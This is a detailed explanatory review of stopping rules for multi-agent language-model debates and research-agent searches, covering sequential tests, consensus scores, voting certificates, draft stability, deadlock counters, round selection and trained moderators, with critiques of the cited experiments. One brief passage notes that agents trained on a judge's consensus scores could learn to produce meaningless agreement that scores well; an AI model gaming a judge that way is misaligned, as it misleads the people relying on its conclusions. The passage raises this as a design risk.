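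If the hypothesis is true, the game is either fair or unfavorable to the gambler. By the optional stopping theorem, which also applied to the neutral model of debate, no rule for when to quit can then raise the gambler's expected wealth above $1. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20, quitting at $20 would bring the expected wealth above $1. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the total. This result is Ville's inequality, and it lets researchers use the current total to decide whether to continue, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains.

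The gambler may change the stake before each answer, and a good stake speeds up the test without affecting its error guarantee. Even with the best stake, the test can be slow. If the model really answers "yes" 90% of the time, reaching $20 takes about 8 answers. At 70% it takes about 36, and at 55% about 600.

### Morandi's rule, step by step

Morandi applies Wald's test to the judge's consensus score, s. After each round, the rule compares the probability of that score in a debate that has converged with its probability in one that has not. These probabilities come from two curves, f₁ for converged debates and f₀ for the others. Morandi uses a Beta distribution for each, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two adjustable parameters.

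In the main worked example, f₀ is Beta(3.5, 6), with an average score of 0.37, and f₁ is Beta(6, 3), with an average of 0.67. For these two curves, a score of s adds

log [ f₁(s) / f₀(s) ] = −0.58 + 2.5 log s − 3 log(1 − s)

to the running total. Scores above about 0.52 raise the total and lower ones reduce it. With both error targets at 5%, the boundaries are again ±2.94.

Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.60 after the first round. That score is about 2.4 times as probable in a converged debate as in an unconverged one, so it adds 0.90 to the total and the debate continues. The second score is 0.70, which is 8.5 times as probable in a converged debate and adds 2.14. The total is now 3.04, so the harness stops after round 2 and reports a consensus. The debate would have ended after round 1 if the first score had been above about 0.76 (consensus) or below about 0.27 (no consensus). If the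 scores stay around 0.52, the total stays near zero and the debate runs to its cap of eight rounds.

The answer itself comes from a majority vote among the agents. The test affects only when that vote takes place.

In simulations with scores drawn from these curves, the rule took 2.38 rounds on average and classified 98.3% of debates correctly. A simpler rule that stopped at the first score of at least 0.85 took 6.79 rounds and classified 79.5% correctly. These results show that the mathematics works if the curves are correct, but they don't show how the rule performs in real debates. Morandi chose the curves by searching for parameters that would produce a planned average number of rounds, so the saving relative to five rounds was built into the simulation.

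### The test with frontier models

The experiment with real debates used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi compared a plain vote, a five-round debate and the sequential rule on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Rounds | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
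| GSM8K, sequential rule | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU, vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU, sequential rule | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the rule used 3.7 times fewer calls than the five-round debate. But the plain vote used fewer still and was at least as accurate on both benchmarks. The margin of error for a difference between two methods is about 4.4 percentage points, so none of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, including the drop from 99% to 97%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that these debates were worth holding, or that stopping them early was better than taking a plain vote.

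On MMLU, almost every debate ran to the cap under this rule, because the judge's scores did not distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement. Under the curves Morandi fitted to debates on 40 separate questions, even a perfect score of 1 adds only about 0.07 to the total, so eight in a row would leave the total far below 2.94.

Morandi argues that the test worked as it should on MMLU, since it found no grounds for stopping early. That is fair statistically, but the harness used 32 calls per question to reach an answer that three calls would have given. A designer could have foreseen this from the calibration debates, before running the rule on the 200 test questions. If the two curves nearly coincide, it is sensible to drop the score and take the vote. The calibration may therefore be more useful than the stopping rule, since it can show a designer, with little compute, whether a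 judge's scores carry any information about correctness.

### Where the method breaks down

Wald's test treats every score as new evidence. Suppose the judge gives 0.60 in each of four rounds because the agents keep repeating themselves. The total reaches 3.58 and the debate ends with apparent evidence of 36 to 1, although the repeated scores add nothing to the first round's 2.4 to 1. Morandi simulated milder versions of this problem. With independent scores, both error rates were below 2%. They rose to between 4% and 5% at a correlation of 0.41 between successive rounds, and to about 7% at 0.6, above the 5% target. Morandi considers correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 plausible for real debates, but the correlation could easily be higher when agents have stopped changing their minds.

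The test also assumes that one hypothesis is true throughout, but a debate is meant to move agents from disagreement to agreement. If the first score is 0.30 and an argument then wins the others over, so that every later score is 0.70, the running total goes from −2.52 to −0.37, 1.77 and 3.91, and the debate ends after round 4. If the first two scores had been 0.70, it would have ended after round 2. The rule makes agents that were persuaded wait longer than agents that agreed from the start. This may be desirable, but the error guarantee doesn't cover it.

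The hypotheses contain a more basic confusion. Morandi defines H₀ as the case where the agents have not converged, "so one more round is justified". Yet when the total reaches the lower boundary, the algorithm accepts H₀ and stops. Strong evidence that the agents still disagree therefore ends the debate instead of extending it. Stopping there would make sense if low scores meant that the agents were unlikely to agree later, but a curve fitted to debates that have not yet converged cannot show this.

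In the experiment with real models, the meaning changed again, because Morandi fitted f₀ to debates that ended in a wrong answer and f₁ to those that ended in a right one. Reaching the lower boundary then suggests that the agents are heading for a wrong answer. The appropriate response to this useful warning would be to look for better evidence or ask a person, and the harness should not report it as a lack of consensus.

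The fitted curves can also lead to wrong verdicts. On GSM8K, f₀ was Beta(13.21, 21.25) and f₁ was Beta(0.55, 0.10). A perfect score adds 266.7 to the total, and 2.94 is enough to stop, so one round was nearly always sufficient. But both parameters of f₁ are below 1, so the curve is U-shaped and rises steeply towards 0 as well as towards 1. By the same formula, a score of 0, which means complete disagreement, adds about 149, and the algorithm would report a consensus. At a score of 0.38, it would report no consensus. Before using such a rule, a designer should plot how much each possible score would add and require that higher scores add more.

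Another weakness is that the same model took part in the debates and scored them in this experiment, so it may have been too likely to identify its own reasoning as the shared position. Morandi also warns against training agents on the judge's scores, since the agents could learn to produce meaningless agreement that scores well.

### Unanimity as the signal

A harness can stop without a judge when every agent gives the same answer. *From Debate to Decision* tests this rule with three different models on 4,158 exam questions, each with ten options. The agents gave initial answers and then debated for three rounds. When the rule stopped a debate before the last round, the agreed answer was right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% in law.

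The agents were much more likely to end in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer if they had disagreed at first. This happened on 469 of the 1,963 questions (24%) on which they first disagreed, and on 117 of the 2,195 (5%) on which they agreed from the start. The disputed questions were presumably harder, which explains part of the gap. But the comparison fits the earlier evidence that debating agents come to share their mistakes, and it is a good reason for a harness to record whether the agents agreed before or after reading one another's responses.

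*From Debate to Decision* calibrates the agents' stated probabilities instead of relying on their agreement. Suppose a designer has 99 past questions with known answers. For each one, the harness averages the probabilities that the agents gave to the correct option, and the designer takes the fifth-lowest of these 99 averages as a threshold. On a new question, the harness keeps every option whose average probability reaches the threshold. If the new question resembles the old ones, the harness will keep the correct option at least 95% of the time. The system acts when only one option is left and otherwise passes the remaining options to a person.

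This caught 82% of the wrong unanimous answers at the final round, but it sent 32% of the right ones to a person. In law, the agents had sometimes given the correct option so little probability that the final threshold was 0.3%, so nearly seven of the ten options survived on average and the method settled only 6% of questions by itself. A much simpler rule, which acts only when the leading option has an average probability of at least 95%, caught 79% of the wrong unanimous answers and held back 27% of the right ones. It needs no past cases to set its threshold, but they are still needed to find out how well it works.

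### Calibration without an answer key

Both Morandi's curves and the probability threshold require past cases with known outcomes, and filling a calibration set can take many more cases than the set contains. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 past debates per subject, divided by outcome. Collecting 25 debates that ended in a wrong answer takes about 400 questions if the agents are right 94% of the time, and 2,500 if they are right 99% of the time. The method in *From Debate to Decision* needs at least 19 cases for a 95% guarantee, because with fewer it has to keep every option.

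For the reward-seeking question, the past questions would most naturally be research questions that were open until recently, like those suggested for comparing debate with a vote. But researchers tend to settle the easier questions first, and agents' agreement may be well founded on questions that one experiment could answer but not on those that several experiments have failed to answer. The 95% guarantee requires the new question to be interchangeable with the past ones, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool. A question that is still open because it is hard does not meet that condition.

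Researchers can also build cases with known answers. They could train a set of small models so that varied training strengthens some trait in half of them, then let the agents investigate without telling them which half. This would produce as many right and wrong conclusions as the budget allows. A planted effect may be easier to find than a natural one, however, which would make the scores look more informative than they are. It would be sensible to build several kinds of cases and check whether curves fitted to one kind work on another.

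Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. If specialists judge which past debates reached a sound conclusion, the curves show how well the score predicts the specialists' approval. If the agents learned from the same literature as the specialists, both may repeat its mistakes.

A designer can also calibrate the score against whether the group later changes its position, which needs no answer key. The harness could run a set of debates on open questions to a generous cap and record which scores came before a change. A high score would then mean that further rounds are unlikely to change what the agents conclude, which is all the designer needs to know to end a debate. However, the developer should not treat the stop as evidence about reward-seeking. Agreement calibrated this way shows only that the discussion is finished, so the developer may still need to look for more evidence.

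### Stopping repeated samples

Some of these difficulties disappear if the agents never talk to each other. A harness can put the same question to a model repeatedly, count the answers and stop when one is far enough ahead. The samples are then independent, at least in the sense that no answer influences the next.

The simplest rule of this kind stops when the remaining calls can no longer change the winner. If five agents vote on a yes-or-no question and the first three say "yes", the harness need not ask the other two. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) applied this rule to votes with a budget of 16 calls. It saved 28% to 30% of the calls and gave the same result as the full vote every time. Because the rule relies only on counting, it doesn't assume that votes are independent. It does require votes to be final, so it works for first answers but not for positions that agents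 may revise in a later round.

The harness must predict the answers it has not yet collected if it is to stop sooner. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) does this with a prior on how often the model gives its most common answer, its second most common, and so on. For example, the most common answer might appear half the time, the second 20% of the time and the others less often. The prior does not specify which answer is the most common. After each sample, the algorithm updates the probability that the answer currently in the lead is the model's most common one, and stops when that probability reaches a chosen level.

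With only two possible answers, this again amounts to waiting for a certain lead. If the favourite appears 70% of the time and the required confidence is 95%, the lead is four, just as in Wald's test. With many answers, an exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the places in the prior, and the number of ways grows very quickly. Huang and colleagues prove that it is enough to track the leader's count, the runner-up's count and the total for all the rest. As the required confidence approaches certainty, a rule using these three counts needs approximately no more samples than the exact calculation. Leaving out the runner-up's count can require considerably more samples, because an answer with half the votes might be far ahead of all the others or almost tied with one of them.

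In a simulation with eight possible answers and 95% required confidence, the method took 12.4 samples on average and found the most frequent answer 96.4% of the time. An earlier rule without a prior took 24.6 samples and found it 99.5% of the time, well above the required 95%.

The researchers then used recorded answers to everyday multiple-choice questions and estimated the prior from other questions in the same set. At 95% confidence, the method stopped after one sample for two of three models, because the first answer was the most frequent one about 95% of the time. The researchers drew each sequence at random from 40 stored answers per question, which guaranteed that the samples were independent, though they might not be in real use.

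Unlike Morandi's curves, this prior needs no answer key, because the developer could estimate it by sampling the model many times on other open questions about training. The prior could still be wrong for a new kind of question, and Huang and colleagues leave open how much damage a biased prior does. Bayesian updating also doesn't automatically remove the problem with repeated looks. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayesian evidence is, contrary to common belief, immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

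### Certificates for free-form answers

Anytime-valid tests can do the same job without a prior. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, first tried Wald's test on the leading answer. It performed well, but its guarantee no longer applied because the leading answer kept changing and the hypotheses came from the same answers used to test them. They then gave each answer its own gambler, who bets that the answer makes up more than half of the model's output. The gamblers split the allowed error rate. When that rate is 5%, the gambler for the first answer to appear has to turn $1 into $40, the second has to reach $120, and later ones need still more.

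A gambler can at most double the money with each bet, and betting on an answer starts only after it first appears, so the harness cannot certify any answer before the seventh sample. A model that splits evenly between two answers will give five identical ones about 6% of the time. So when five copies of the same model agree before any debate, a harness cannot even conclude with 95% confidence that most further copies would agree with them.

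On open questions, agents may still give answers that have not appeared yet. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when testing whether an answer named in advance is the model's most frequent one. The named answer has to beat the runner-up convincingly, and a lower bound on its share has to exceed an upper bound on the share of any unseen answer. At a 5% error rate, that upper bound is about 60% after five samples, 35% after twelve and 12% after fifty. On emergency-room cases where one model's answers were highly concentrated, the test succeeded at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. When two answers are nearly tied, the test may need far more samples than is practical.

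Someone still has to decide which free-form answers count as the same. If the harness merges two qualified versions of "yes", the merged answer may have a clear majority even though neither version has one alone. The designer should write down the grouping rule before sampling starts, because changing it afterwards could produce whatever majority they hoped for.

### The most frequent answer and the true one

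Even a perfect certificate of this kind identifies only the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on everyday questions, the rule without a prior identified Qwen-2.5-72B's most frequent answer on every question at 97.5% required confidence. That answer was correct 87.6% of the time. More samples could not have helped with the rest, because the model's most frequent answer was wrong. Singh and Chowdhury make the same point about their method, which quickly certifies a wrong answer when the model is confidently mistaken.

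A majority is more trustworthy when the agents' mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers. Li and Li calculate an example in which a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong one 60% of the time and no answer otherwise. If all the mistakes fall on the same wrong answer, a vote of 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time. If they spread evenly over 32 wrong answers, it is right 88.7% of the time. Arithmetic slips may well spread out in this way, but a misconception about reward-seeking that all five agents picked up from the same blog post would lead them to the same wrong answer.

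A designer can try to keep samples from repeating the same mistake by varying the question. Li and Li gave a small model a word-sorting task and shuffled the input words for each sample. Single answers were about as accurate as before, but the accuracy of the vote rose by 21.1 percentage points because the model no longer repeated the same mistake. For the reward-seeking question, the harness could reword the question for each sample, as it should when repeating a whole discussion, and also shuffle the evidence. If the favourite answer changes with the wording, the agreement depended partly on how the question was phrased, which more samples with the original wording would not have revealed.

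## Other signs of convergence, and which round to keep

Besides checking for agreement, a harness can look for signs that another round would change little, such as steady vote counts, drafts that barely change, or agents that keep trading the same two answers. Morandi's test adds up evidence of agreement over the whole debate, while rules based on these signs mostly compare each round with the one before. These rules can therefore end a debate in which the agents still disagree.

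### When the votes stop changing

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses panels of seven agents to judge, for example, which of two chatbot replies is better. After each round, an algorithm counts how many of the seven agents are right on each question in a test set. It fits a curve to these counts and compares it with the previous round's curve. All the debates stop once the curve has barely changed for two rounds in a row.

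The curve is a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions. A single Beta-Binomial describes how many of seven agents answer correctly when their chance of being right varies from question to question. A mixture of two can have two peaks, which suits these debates because the agents on a panel soon tended to be either all correct or all wrong.

The algorithm measures the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative versions of the two curves. Suppose the agents' fitted success rate is below one half on 40% of questions after round 3 and on 43% after round 4. If the gap is no larger at any other success rate, the statistic is 0.03, under the threshold of 0.05.

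Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the debates stopped after two to eight rounds, or about five on average. They lost between 0 and 1.03 percentage points of accuracy compared with the full ten rounds. But a low fixed limit would have saved more. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule took four to eight rounds and was only 0.03 to 0.61 points more accurate than a fixed three rounds, well within the margin of error. (The paper's text describes this as using fewer rounds, which its own figures contradict.)

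Comparing an early stop only with a longer debate can also miss accuracy lost in the first few rounds. On a set of sports questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with a majority vote, 73.7% when the rule stopped the debate, and 74.0% after ten rounds. Stopping early was only 0.3 points worse than debating for ten rounds, but about eight points worse than the vote. Hu and colleagues prove that debate should beat a vote under certain assumptions, which evidently did not hold here.

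The algorithm counts right answers, so it needs an answer key. When every question has the same two options, a designer could count votes for the first option instead. Even then, the statistic describes the whole set of debates and can miss changes that cancel out. If ten panels out of a hundred move from all "yes" to all "no" and ten others move the opposite way, the statistic is zero although a fifth of the verdicts have reversed. A single question about reward-seeking gives only one count per round, so there is no curve to fit. The method is more useful for choosing a fixed number of rounds for a batch of similar questions.

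### When the draft stops changing

When agents write a report, a harness can compare the drafts instead of counting votes. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, stops when successive drafts stop changing in meaning. One agent writes an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six drafts. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If e_t is the embedding of draft t, the distance from the previous draft is

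d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1})

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The loop stops when the distance has been below 0.06 for two revisions in a row, so it can return the third draft at the earliest.

One of the questions was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first draft had 16 words and the second had 82, and the distance between them was 0.144. The next two distances were 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft and skipped the last two. The text grew from 110 words to 162 between the third and fourth drafts, a change that the distance of 0.007 hardly reflects.

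Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The rule used 38% fewer tokens than always writing six drafts, and the average quality score differed by 0.004. The scores came from a small judge model and were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. Little of the saving came from measuring meaning. About 80% of distances were below the threshold, and always stopping after three drafts saved 53% of the tokens with no detectable loss in quality.

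A fuller version of the rule also stopped the loop when the judge's score did not rise. This version averaged only 2.4 drafts, but its answers were no better than the six-draft loop's, and it used 129% more tokens because the judge had to score every draft. Another version stopped when the critic approved the draft, but it saved no drafts because the critic never approved one before the sixth.

More seriously, embedding distance can miss a small edit that reverses a research report's conclusion. "Ten task families produce more reward-seeking than one" and "ten task families produce no more reward-seeking than one" share nearly all their words, and in a long report, swapping one for the other may barely move the embedding. A harness should therefore extract the main conclusion from each draft and compare the conclusions separately. Some false alarms are still likely, since a thorough rewording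 can raise the distance when the conclusion is the same.

### Swapped answers and deadlock

Agents can also keep changing their answers without getting closer to agreement. If one agent says A and the other says B, each may find the other's argument convincing and switch, so they still disagree, with their positions reversed. A harness that tracks only the vote count would record no change, while one that waits for each agent to stop changing its answer might run until it reaches the cap on rounds.

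*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two counters to decide when to end a debate. Two agents built on different models first answer independently, and they debate only if they disagree. The exchange counter rises by one each time the agents swap answers, and the deadlock counter rises by one each time both keep their differing answers. Each counter returns to zero when its pattern breaks. If either reaches two, the debate ends and further agents vote, some after reading a summary of the debate and some without seeing it.

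On MMLU, the system used 2,753 tokens per question without these checks and 1,977 with them, and accuracy was almost the same (86.0% and 86.3%). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the checks cut tokens from 4,180 to 3,724, and accuracy was 54.0% with them and 51.5% without. That accuracy difference is about five questions, so the evidence that the checks reduce token use is much stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

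Initial agreement was much more reliable than agreement reached through debate. The two agents agreed before any debate on 80% of MMLU questions and were right on 92% of those. When they reached agreement through debate, they were right 64% of the time. A later vote on the questions they could not settle was right 62% of the time. *From Debate to Decision* reports a similar gap. In both cases, the debated questions were probably harder.

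The counters miss longer cycles. If the agents' answers go from A and B to B and C, then to C and A, then back to A and B, neither counter moves. A harness could detect this by storing every combination of positions and checking whether the current one has occurred before. Agents can also make progress on their reasons while their answers are deadlocked, so the harness should check the ledger for changes before it ends the debate.

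### When information gain levels off

If agents state probabilities, a harness can measure smaller changes than a switch from one answer to another. In Chang and Chang (2025), *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, two agents give a probability for each possible answer, and a moderator program averages them, with more weight for the agent whose arguments a panel of judge models rates higher. The program then calculates the entropy H of the average, which is zero when one answer is certain. The information gain in round t, with n possible answers, is

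gain = max(0, H before the round − H after the round) / log n

The program also tracks how far apart the two agents' probabilities are. It stops when both the fall in disagreement and the gain have been small for two rounds in a row, provided the evidence the agents cite is relevant enough and overlaps enough. By default, a gain below about 0.02 counts as small.

On 1,500 cases of diagnosis from symptoms, the system was right 77.8% of the time after an average of 2.7 rounds. A debate with fixed opposing roles was right 74.1% of the time after 3.3 rounds, and a vote among 20 answers was right 73.9% of the time. The system also filters evidence and gradually makes the agents less combative. Chang and Chang measured the effects of several of these parts by removing them one at a time, but they never removed the stopping rule, so nobody knows how much it contributed.

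Their two detailed examples also fit the rule poorly. In both, the agents had simply come to agree. For a patient with dengue fever, the disagreement between the agents fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and the debate ended even though the last round had brought the largest fall. For a patient with hepatitis C, only the final change was small, although the rule requires two small changes.

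The formula replaces negative gains with zero, so growing doubt counts as a lack of progress. Suppose an agent points out that the o3 comparison does not separate the variety of training from its length, and the average probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Entropy rises by half a bit, so the recorded gain is zero. The formula for disagreement also records zero when the gap between the agents widens. Two such rounds could end the debate just after the agents find a real problem. A designer can avoid this by measuring the size of the change in either direction.

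The program also produces some of the convergence it measures. It first instructs the agents to challenge each other aggressively, then to build on points of agreement when progress slows. Disagreement might then fall because the instructions changed. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a debate system for extracting information from text, has a related problem. It stops when one candidate clearly leads or when the probabilities barely change between rounds. But it also gives less and less weight to arguments that have repeatedly lost ground, which is part of why the changes shrink.

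After stopping, Chang and Chang's system lists the evidence that would reduce the remaining doubt, such as a blood test that distinguishes dengue from a similar disease. This list may be more useful than the stopping rule. For the developer, a list of training experiments would serve the same purpose.

### A debate that settles on a mistake

Suppose varied training does increase reward-seeking, so the right answer to the developer's question is "yes". Five agents debate the question for four rounds, and after each round one of them revises a joint draft. The numbers below are invented.

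| | Votes for "yes" | Average probability of "yes" | Information gain | Distance between drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | | |
| Round 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Round 2 | 1 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Round 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Round 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Simplified versions of the rules would have these results.

| Rule | When it stops | Result |
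|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | Before the debate | "Yes" |
| Draft changes by less than 0.06 twice running | After round 3 | "No" |
| Information gain is below 0.02 twice running | After round 4 | "No" |
| No agent changes its answer twice running | After round 4 | Disagreement, so further agents vote |
| All agents agree | Not by round 4 | None yet |

The largest information gain comes in round 2, when the group becomes more confident in the wrong answer. That round counts as quiet under the rule based on drafts, because the agent writing the draft changed only a few words when another vote moved to "no". The deadlock rule does best of those that wait for the debate because it brings in agents that have not taken part, though those agents may still share the mistake.

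The stops after rounds 3 and 4 are sensible as predictions about the debate, because another round with the same agents, evidence and instructions would probably change little. But stability cannot show which answer is right, since every number in the first table could be the same if the right answer were "no". New evidence could also still change the agents' views, and a single training experiment might change all five.

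Agreement and accuracy sometimes stabilize together. In a pilot with 50 GPQA questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity and accuracy both rose quickly and levelled off by about round 4, so the main experiment used four rounds. Without the correct answers, the researchers could not have known from the agreement curve that this was a good place to stop.

### Why the last round need not be the best

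Deciding when to stop a debate is separate from deciding which round's answer to report, but most systems combine the two by reporting whatever the agents hold at the end. A rule may correctly stop the debate in round 4 because nothing more will happen, even though the best answer came in round 1.

Later rounds can be worse because agents replace their earlier work and build on one another's errors. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) finds ordinary debate vulnerable to mistakes in the previous round's messages. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two agents exchanged feedback for one to five rounds, and a single round gave the highest final accuracy, 79.7%. One of the two models did worse in longer debates mainly because it got stuck in loops instead of advancing the discussion. Liu and colleagues' system scored 55.1% on GPQA with a limit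 of two rounds, 54.0% with four and 50.0% with six.

In Shrivastava's test, the first draft was the best practical choice. Its average quality score was 0.700, compared with 0.670 for the sixth draft, and it used 86% fewer tokens. The difference in quality could be due to chance, and the answers were so short that one draft was often enough. A long research report may gain more from revision, but the result is a good reason to compare the last draft with the first before assuming that the revisions helped.

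### How much a better choice could add

To estimate how much perfect selection would raise scores, Shrivastava added an oracle, an idealised rule that uses the scores to pick the best draft for each question. It averaged 0.785, which is 0.115 above the sixth draft and 0.085 above the first. Shrivastava concludes that stopping early to save tokens is easy and that finding the best round is the open problem.

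Much of that lead may be due to chance, however, because the oracle chose drafts by the same noisy scores that were used to measure its success. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest of the six scores would still be about 0.11 above the average. Rescoring the chosen drafts with a different judge would show how much of the lead is real. The judge also had the correct answer to each question.

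*DREAM* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no answer key. The system records how certain each agent is after every round. If an agent's certainty has fallen far enough by the end, the system replaces its final answer with the answer it gave in the earlier round when it was most certain. The required fall is larger for agents whose certainty fluctuated more during the debate, so that ordinary variation does not trigger a replacement. A judge then receives one answer from each agent.

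This could recover a right answer that an agent reluctantly gave up. It could also undo a correction, since an agent may be very sure of a mistake at first and only fairly sure of the right answer later. In the invented debate above, choosing the round in which the group was most confident would not help. The average probability of the leading answer was 60% at the start and 72% after round 4, so the harness would keep the last round and report "no".

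### A moderator that stops and picks

*Meta-Moderator* replaces hand-written thresholds with a trained moderator model. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the debaters' latest responses, then either outputs "continue" or stops the debate and chooses an answer based on their reasoning.

The researchers trained the moderator by reinforcement learning on recorded debates about 500 school mathematics questions and 500 MMLU questions. For each recorded round, the moderator tried eight decisions. Each decision earned points for following the required format, and more for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer or continuing when none did. If the decision was to stop, a correct final answer earned further points. This training requires an answer key, although the moderator is not given one in use.

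The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, when all the agents used Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained moderator stops the debate and picks the answer | 35.8% |
| Trained moderator only stops; a judge model picks | 33.6% |
| Trained moderator only stops; a majority vote picks | 29.4% |
| Trained moderator only picks, after three rounds | 28.0% |
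| Untrained moderator does both | 33.8% |
| One agent reasons step by step, without a debate | 33.6% |

The full system did best, but it beat a single agent by only 11 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The majority vote probably scored low partly because there were only two debaters, and a vote between two agents cannot settle a disagreement. The trained moderator did worse than the untrained one when it had to pick after exactly three rounds. Its skill at picking may depend on stopping while the debaters' responses still contain a good answer.

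Training the moderator mainly improved its choice among answers the debaters had already given. On 500 MMLU questions, the right answer had appeared by the time the moderator stopped the debate in 385 debates with the untrained moderator and 351 with the trained one, which tended to stop sooner. But the untrained moderator gave a wrong answer in 77 of those debates, compared with 15 for the trained one. Accuracy therefore rose from 61.6% to 67.2%, even though fewer debates had produced the right answer.

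No choice of round can help when the right answer never appears, as happened in 313 of the 500 MATH500 debates with the trained moderator. In such cases, the training rewards continuing even if the debate is hopeless. The moderator has no option to declare a disagreement, ask for an experiment or give up. Its training did carry over to other benchmarks, such as MATH500, but all of those have short answers and an answer key. To use the moderator on the reward-seeking question, a designer would have to add the missing options and train it on research questions that have since been answered.

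Without such a moderator, a harness can still choose a draft in a separate step. It can save the agents' first answers and every later draft, remove the round numbers, shuffle the drafts, and give them to a reader who took no part in the debate. The reader can check each draft against the ledger for lost evidence and unanswered objections. A second reader should then assess the chosen draft from scratch, since the first reader's choice may partly reflect luck. If the readers cannot tell which draft is better, the developer might as well get the shortest one, with a note of how the votes changed.

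## When to stop searching for evidence

Five agents may agree about reward-seeking because none of them has found the document that would change their minds. More debate will not find that document, and a consensus score can be just as high without it. The search for evidence therefore needs its own stopping rule that accounts for what the agents may have missed.

Agents can miss many relevant documents. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) ran seven research agents on three sets of questions whose relevant documents people had already identified. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of obscure factual questions, about 20% of those documents never appeared in any agent's search results. The share was about 35% for a set of legal questions and 40% for a set that draws on translated Chinese, Russian and Persian documents. Even if the seven agents had shared their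 search results, they would have seen no sign that these documents existed.

### How research agents decide to stop

Many research agents decide for themselves when to stop searching, following a written instruction. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) includes the prompts of a system that writes and updates research reports. The system's search agent should stop when it has completed its plan, when it has enough consistent evidence on the core tasks, when it thinks the task cannot proceed, or when "the marginal benefit of further searching is very low". It also stops after four search rounds, unless the user sets a different maximum.

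Low marginal benefit is a sensible criterion for stopping. Elsewhere in the prompt, Chen and Bao tell the agent to use fewer search rounds only if more searching is unlikely to change its conclusions materially, but they give it no way to estimate how likely that is. The agent has to guess about undiscovered documents from the ones it has found, and the default cap is the same for easy and hard questions.

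*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can tell that they have found everything. Many of its 900 tasks ask for a complete list, such as every country with one to two million people that meets certain health criteria, and the agent doesn't know how long the list should be. As of January 2026, the best agent, Gemini Deep Research, had an average F1 score of 81.9%, which combines the share of its items that are correct with the share of the correct items it found. But the agent gave exactly the right answer on only 66% of tasks. On 10% it found every correct item but added wrong ones, on about 14% it found some correct items and missed others, and on the remaining 10% it found none.

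A list with nine of the ten correct items and no wrong ones has an F1 of 95%, so a high average F1 can hide many incomplete lists. Newer models probably do better, but an agent that searches longer for missing items also has more chances to add wrong ones.

Some searches end too early because the agent cannot open a source. On one task, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, could not open it, and stopped. Gemini's agent went on to other sources and got part of the answer. A harness should record such a source as unread, so that nobody takes the missing information as evidence that it doesn't exist.

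### Signals that a search has gone stale

Soudani and colleagues also found that most agents kept searching long after they had stopped learning anything. In one run, the agent had already identified the right answer but kept checking a minor detail with nearly the same query. The researchers therefore built a controller that computes four signals after every search without an answer key.

Document novelty is the share of results that the agent has not seen before. If it has already seen three of the five documents a search returns, novelty is 0.4. Query diversity is the difference in meaning between the latest query and the previous one, measured by the same cosine distance that Shrivastava used to compare drafts. For coverage, the controller breaks the question into criteria, scores each 1 if the evidence covers it, 0.5 if it partly covers it and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores.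 The fourth signal, similarity to the original question, is used to detect drift from it.

A language model reads these signals and then lets the agent continue, gives it a very different query, or stops the search. Its instructions set no numerical thresholds, but novelty is the main signal, and the model should stop the search only when novelty has stayed near zero and several new queries have failed to raise it.

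The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Searches alone | Searches with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| CPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
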